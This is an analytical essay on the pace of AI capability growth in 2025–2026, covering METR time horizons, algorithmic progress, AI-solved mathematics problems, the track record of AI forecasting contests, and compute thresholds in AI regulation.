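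The internal models help distinguish a jump from a slope change. Mowshowitz considers it defensible to see a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate in the public models alone, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Both may be right, since dprkay's version still includes a lasting acceleration, though a smaller one than there would be without the jump.

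Measurement was also getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR's Megan Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with public models.

### A late change of target?

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist (2024) suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the result of large-scale reinforcement learning reaching the company a year after it reached OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the industry's break in 2024 was a break in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such break then, but they sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, which is visible even in the public ECI. On this account, each company accelerated about twofold once, rather than the whole frontier accelerating twice.

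METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account, and so does Opus 4.6's weak score on olympiad proofs, which GPT-5.4 had nearly mastered. But Anthropic had already released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in February 2025. The delay would have to be in how much reinforcement learning Anthropic used, or on what tasks, and neither is public. METR, which had access to internal data that nostalgebraist did not, still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

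The two explanations lead to different predictions. If Anthropic was late to scale up training for a particular target, its progress should settle at a new steady rate and slow once that training takes up much of its budget. If AI assistance is the main cause, better models should keep speeding up the research, and the line should bend further upwards.

### How much AI must help to double progress

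Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimated how far AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Suppose computing power and better algorithms normally contribute half of progress each. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the speed-up in algorithmic progress is the square root of the speed-up in labour. Tripling the rate of algorithmic progress then takes nine times as much effective labour. Her full range is 4 to 9, and she raises the figure to about 10 because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of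 about 12.

Anthropic's own estimate in April was much less favourable to AI. The company calculated that doubling progress would take a boost of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the fourfold boost it had measured. On that estimate, a twelvefold boost would not be enough, and something else would have to explain more of the acceleration. The disagreement is about how much extra labour helps when computing power is limited, and METR's public evidence doesn't resolve it.

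Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of this size. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the main threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than the progress it had observed.

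AI assistance speeds up progress without requiring a new training target, although it may depend on an earlier one. Researchers get the most use from models that can finish long coding tasks, and training on such tasks presumably helped create those models. A change of target can therefore raise capability twice, first by improving the models and later through the research they speed up.

### New targets, data and efficiency

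Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 strengthened the case that compute was not the main cause of recent improvement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says the figure includes reinforcement learning, and a commenter there adds that Mythos Preview could still have used more. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, 10^26 operations is only about five times what GPT-4 took in 2022. Kaplan also wrote that recent growth in capabilities had come mostly from algorithmic progress.

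However, "algorithmic progress" is a broad category. Epoch AI defines software progress by the compute it saves, as a compute-equivalent gain does, so the measure doesn't distinguish between a better optimiser, cleaner data and a new training target.

Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ enormously, partly because they measure different things. A paper by Ho and colleagues, covering 2012 to 2023, found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts this with its own estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, which includes post-training. Ho and colleagues' later work on combined benchmarks gave about sixfold. If pretraining methods still supplied a factor of three, other improvements would supply a factor of two under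 the sixfold estimate and a factor of 5 to 20 under MIRI's.

That subtraction is only a rough guide because the estimates cover different years and tests. Reasoning models also get part of their score from inference compute, which training compute doesn't include. Developers may also have trained recent models on material that resembles the benchmarks.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he is not an expert on training language models, tried to break down the total in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer design and its proper tuning, have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. He doubts the larger estimates, partly because some ideas save more compute as models grow. If a design reduces compute by a factor of 2 in a small model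 and 20 in a large one, a developer who adopts it once and then only scales up will appear to have made a further tenfold improvement in algorithms.

His best illustration is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses at the factors:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
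|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |
| All four multiplied | 600 |

Better data is the largest factor in Byrnes's estimate. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learns from carefully selected educational text. The factors are guesses that Byrnes chose to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

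He leaves RLHF, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and tools out of the calculation because he doesn't think efficiency is the right measure for them. He links this to a view he associates with Christiano, that people soon approach the limit of how efficiently they can do a given thing unless they start doing something different. On that view, changing the training target matters more than years of refinement. But nanochat also shows how much a developer can gain by changing the data while still training a model to predict text.

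Pretraining error can partly separate the two because, as Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. If two models had equal error after pretraining and one ended up far more capable, the difference would have to come from later training or from aspects of pretraining that the error doesn't measure. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error curves that keep falling, so better pretraining was still contributing in late 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower error than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Compute, data and methods can all lower the error, and the curve doesn't show how much each contributed.

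### The mathematics results of 2026

The most dramatic results of 2026 were in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on LessWrong by djbinder in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.

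A new training target is an obvious possible cause. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it had no good automatic way to check them. The program Lean can check proofs written in its formal language, so it could supply a verifiable reward. OpenAI's refutation came with such a proof. Another AI model can also grade proofs written in ordinary language. Anthropic used a panel of three models to grade the olympiad proofs and took the lowest score.

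But a developer can use a checker on a finished proof without having trained the model with one. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 98% on olympiad proofs, up from 42% for Opus 4.6, but doesn't attribute the gain to any new kind of training. Its account of the refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human input, but doesn't identify the cause of the model's ability. Stronger base models and more inference compute could also have contributed.

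AI's ability seems to extend to proofs of many kinds, whatever training produced it, and the kinds of problem it solved provide a little more evidence of this. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. If training on checkable answers had produced a narrow skill, one might expect AI to do best at finding counterexamples, because they are often easy to verify.

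## 2021–2026: What forecasters expected, and how to forecast the next change

Almost nobody forecast these results in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

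Forecasts can be wrong because developers adopt a new training target, because more computing power goes into models than expected, or because forecasters draw overly cautious conclusions from what they already know. Forecasters who were too cautious can raise their estimates next time, but those who missed a new training target need a way to anticipate the next one.

### The MATH contest of 2021

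In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had released the MATH benchmark, set up a contest with $5,000 in prizes for each question. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probabilities for the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). A second group, which Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a longer-range forecast, had given only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even in 2026.

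The record came from Minerva, which Google built by training its base model PaLM further on mathematical text. Lewkowycz and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, give the score at each step:

- PaLM, with 540 billion parameters: 8.8%
- after further training on mathematical text: 33.6%
- with the most common answer from many attempts: 50.3%

The contest's forecasters failed to anticipate Minerva's specialised training and extra inference compute. They hadn't underestimated the effect of scale alone, since PaLM was about three times the size of GPT-3 and still scored below the forecast. Minerva learned by predicting text, so the training target hadn't strictly changed, but Google had put serious effort into a subject that developers had mostly neglected. Christiano's rule predicts a sudden rise in such cases.

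Google published the result on the day the question closed. If it had published a day later, the best score at closing would still have been below 10%, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. When progress comes in steps this large, a single question with a fixed closing date is a poor test of a forecaster.

The forecasters also expected 57.1% on the MMLU exam, but the best model, Chinchilla, reached about 68%. That gain came from pretraining, which used computing power more efficiently than it had for earlier models. But progress was slower than the forecasters expected on a test of recognising images altered to fool the model.

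A year later, several forecasters did much better. Steinhardt had published his own forecast with a list of the improvements he expected. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the public forecasting site Metaculus was about as accurate as he was (Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low.

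OpenAI set the 2023 record by tuning GPT-4 on step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer. The researchers only wanted to make the solutions easier to split into steps, but Steinhardt suspected the tuning had also raised accuracy by about eight points. The tuning closely resembled STaR, the 2022 method for training a model on its own correct solutions. A forecasting contest had therefore shown an early sign of reasoning training more than a year before o1, but nobody recognized it as one.

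The contest also banned calculators, so GPT-4's score of 84.3% with a code interpreter later that summer would not have counted. An accurate forecast of what a model can do without tools can still miss much of what users gain.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a wider range of questions in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events of many kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what later happened in AI:

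| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is the clearest case of a forecast failing because developers changed what they trained for. Contestants must write full proofs, and the AI systems that reached gold level were reasoning models, which did not exist at the time of the forecasting tournament. Extrapolating from 2022 scores would have given little reason to expect gold by 2025.

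Inattention also played a part, as many superforecasters gave their first answers on MATH without considering Minerva. According to Steinhardt, their initial forecast for 2024 put only a 5% chance on a score above 55%, even though Minerva had already reached 50.3%. They raised the forecast later in the tournament.

The participants overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Doubling every forecast of technological progress to correct for caution would have made these errors worse.

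Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules: assume that nothing changes, or extend the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

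### Forecasts since 2024

In his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, a date that hasn't passed yet. He also expected a small amount of reinforcement learning to let models reason for much longer, and o1 showed within months that he was right. For the second forecast, he had identified a valuable ability that developers weren't yet training for and a training method that might produce it.

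By 2025 reasoning training was public, and most forecasts were still too low. Todd compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The forecasts in this table are for the end of 2026 unless the table gives another date:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
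|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Programming contest problems (LiveCodeBench Pro) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (the scenario *AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

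The revenue figures are annual rates. Some forecasts were instead too high. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove to be one of them. Greenblatt had thought there was a good case for expecting a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but the first model that METR estimated at above eight hours arrived about six months later.

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also thought in percentage points rather than odds. A rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of success, as does a rise from 10% to 20%, but a rise from 10% to 12% increases them by only about a quarter.

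A forecast halfway between the old and new trends would have been only slightly wrong on a broad index. Between February 2025 and June 2026, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models rose 18.2 points on the ECI. The older trend implied 8.2, so the halfway forecast was 13.2, which is five points too low, or about four months of progress at the new rate. But scores on FrontierMath reached 94% more than three years before Todd had expected a score that high. Mathematics was improving much faster than the average, and a forecast based on the average couldn't show that.

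These misses came mainly from caution about a change that had already happened. The training target was public by then, and forecasters had to judge how long it would keep producing gains. The miss on open mathematical problems is harder to explain. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas. Nobody had good data on how far the training would carry over from the first kind to the second.

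### The slowdown that forecasters expected in 2026

When METR revised its time horizons in January 2026, one forecaster argued that their fast growth was temporary. Horizons had recently been doubling about every three and a half months, which the forecaster attributed mostly to companies scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low base. The forecaster expected growth to slow during 2026, as reinforcement learning came to use a large share of computing power, and to return to doubling every seven months by 2027.

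If the fast period lasted two years, horizons would be about ten times as long as on the old trend, a gain equal to two years of progress at the old rate.

In early 2026, by contrast, the measured horizon grew faster than it would have by doubling every seven months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. At the seven-month rate, the horizon would not have reached 12 hours until July. However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this measurement alone is compatible with almost no progress or a very large jump.

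The horizon at 80% success is easier to measure because the tasks are shorter. It was about one hour for Opus 4.6, according to Todd, and the best model reached three hours in April. A threefold rise would take 11 months at the old rate. But Anthropic also announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, so the rise may have been another one-off jump.

Later evidence still shows no slowdown on tasks that a computer can check. METR released new measurements in November with much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is also evidence against a slowdown, and Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration.

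Naam (2026) disagrees about what such measurements mean for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons projected from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published for tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than projected. Part of the gap in length is unsurprising, since METR's tasks, unlike real projects, are self-contained. The slower growth is a more serious objection, although it covers only four months.

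The slowdown forecast therefore looks wrong for benchmarks in 2026, but the date it gave for a full return to the old rate hasn't arrived yet. Its reasoning may also be partly right. If the gains from scaling up reinforcement learning did shrink, AI assistance with research could have made up the difference, and public scores wouldn't show that this had happened.

### Extending the overall trend

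The simplest way to forecast is to extend a line through past scores. This doesn't require guessing what developers will train for next, because the line already includes the effects of earlier changes in what they trained for. The forecast will stay roughly right if such changes keep happening about as often and have about as much effect.

The difficulty is deciding where the line starts. Extending Opus 4.5's horizon to the end of 2026 with each of METR's doubling times gives very different forecasts:

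| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 122 hours |

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours, close to the long-run trend, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours, close to the trend since 2024. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which scores her January forecasts, also finds her time-horizon forecast too conservative. Forecasters who extend the long-run trend assume that the last change of training target gave a temporary boost, while those who extend the trend since 2024 assume that its effect on growth will last.

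A forecaster can also predict the growth rate correctly and still get the number of hours wrong, because METR's figures for how long tasks take people may be off. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is more than one doubling, or about five months of growth at the rate since 2023.

A trend can also fail because computing power stops growing as fast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tie the two together:

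future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Growth here means growth in logarithms. If compute grows half as fast, horizons double every 14 months instead of every seven. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, they estimated that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029, as the simple trend predicts. At 80% success, the delay was seven years.

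Their formula assumes that the ratio between the two growth rates stays fixed. But METR's doubling time since 2023 is a third shorter than its long-run figure, so horizons have been growing about 50% faster. Unless compute also sped up by that much, the ratio has changed, as one would expect after a change of target. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that computing power limits research and labour doesn't, which rules out an acceleration from AI researchers.

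### A separate curve for each training target

Forecasters can also model the gains from each kind of training as an S-shaped curve, as Khatri and colleagues did for reinforcement learning, and add the curves together. This can predict a slowdown that a straight line would miss.

An invented example shows how far apart the two methods can be. Suppose pretraining adds 6 points a year to an index that starts at 100. Developers adopt a new training target, which adds 2 points in its first year, 8 in each of the next two, 2 in the fourth and nothing after that. By year 3 the index is at 136, having risen 14 points in each of the last two years. The table compares two forecasts with what would happen if developers began a second new target, with the same pattern of gains, at the end of year 3:

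| | Straight line | S-curve | Outcome with a second new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 136 | 136 | 136 |
| Year 4 | 150 | 144 | 146 |
| Year 5 | 164 | 150 | 160 |
| Year 6 | 178 | 156 | 174 |

By year 6 the forecasts are 22 points apart. The S-curve describes the first target perfectly but is 18 points too low, because it leaves out the second. The straight line is only 4 points too high, although it contains no information about training.

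The straight line implicitly assumes that developers will find a new target every two and a half years. Pretraining supplies 6 of the line's 14 points a year, so new targets have to supply the other 8, and each target is worth 20 points in total. The S-curve forecast assumes that developers never find another target. A forecaster can often judge how likely developers are to find new targets more easily than the slope of a line, for example by asking which ones they are working on.

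S-curves are also hard to fit early. METR declines to fit one to its time horizons because the start of an S-curve looks like exponential growth, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Outsiders rarely have the partial training results that Khatri and colleagues used.

### Testing small models for a skill

Forecasters can sometimes predict an ability before ordinary tests detect it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) took tasks on which small models score no better than chance and finetuned the models on different amounts of task data. Finetuned models begin to improve at a smaller size than untuned ones, so the results can show how close the untuned models are to improving. In some cases, the method correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

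If training compute grows fourfold a year, that is about a year's warning. The method is useful for changes of target because researchers can try the extra training directly, instead of waiting for a developer to do it at full scale.

This kind of test can also give false reassurance. Instruction tuning made FLAN's smaller models worse at unseen tasks, and GPT-2 couldn't improve at arithmetic by learning from its own solutions. A test on one small model would have missed the benefits of both methods. Snell and colleagues reduce this risk by fitting a curve across several models and amounts of data, but that doesn't work for a kind of training that has no effect at small scale. Long tasks also take a lot of work to test this way, since each one needs an environment and a way to check the result.

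### Looking for skills that developers don't yet train

None of these methods identifies the next training target, but Christiano's rule suggests looking for it by listing valuable skills that models lack and asking why developers aren't training for them. A skill is a good candidate if developers could soon build a reward for it and models already succeed at it some of the time. Reasoning met both conditions in 2023, since mathematics problems had checkable answers and GPT-4 solved many of them.

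METR's November tests suggest candidates for the next change. Models did worse at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America).

These two tasks would probably respond differently to training. A model can get slightly better at scoring arguments, so a developer with enough expert scores could reward small improvements. If a model almost never designs a useful new test, reinforcement learning has almost no successes to build on, and an expert has to judge every attempt. Developers would first need better base models or a way to reward partial progress. The jump in judging work would therefore probably come before the jump in inventing it, although no published experiment has compared the two.

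This approach can suggest where a jump may happen but not when. Developers' secrecy makes the timing even harder to predict. A skill can also improve without being trained directly, as may have happened with the mathematical discoveries of 2026. A sensible forecast would use the overall trend for a broad index and give a much wider range for any skill that looks ready for training.

### Rules that depend on training compute

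Lawmakers face the same forecasting problem when they decide which AI models to regulate. Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

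This works well only if compute tracks capability. By Epoch AI's estimates, the original GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. GPT-4 is above the threshold and R1 is below it, although R1 scores 13.5 points higher on the ECI, a gap equal to about two years of progress at the rate before reasoning models.

About half of that lead came with the step from V3 to R1. The Act also counts training after pretraining, but reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used less than 4% as much compute as pretraining. An increase that small will almost never put a model over the threshold, however much ability it adds.

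Gradual efficiency gains also weaken a fixed threshold. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 4 × 10^23 in three years. Regulators can plan for a steady decline, but a change in what developers train for could have the same effect in months. If a new training method is worth a fivefold increase in pretraining compute, an ability that used to need 10^25 operations needs only 2 × 10^24 as soon as developers learn the method.

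Limiting compute wouldn't reliably prevent such discoveries. Barnett examined 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta and DeepSeek used in their open models. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and nine needed almost none. He left out post-training, where experiments have often needed even less compute.

A count of training operations also leaves out inference compute. OpenAI's December 2024 version of o3 solved more of ARC Prize's puzzles in its expensive setup than in its cheaper one, but both setups would count the same under a training threshold.

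A change in what a model is trained for can also affect who has to follow the rules. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the developer of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Giving an open base model the kind of reasoning training R1-Zero received would use far less than that.

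The Act lets the Commission correct for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its test results and number of users, and it can change the threshold as technology develops. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a higher threshold, 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took fewer operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.
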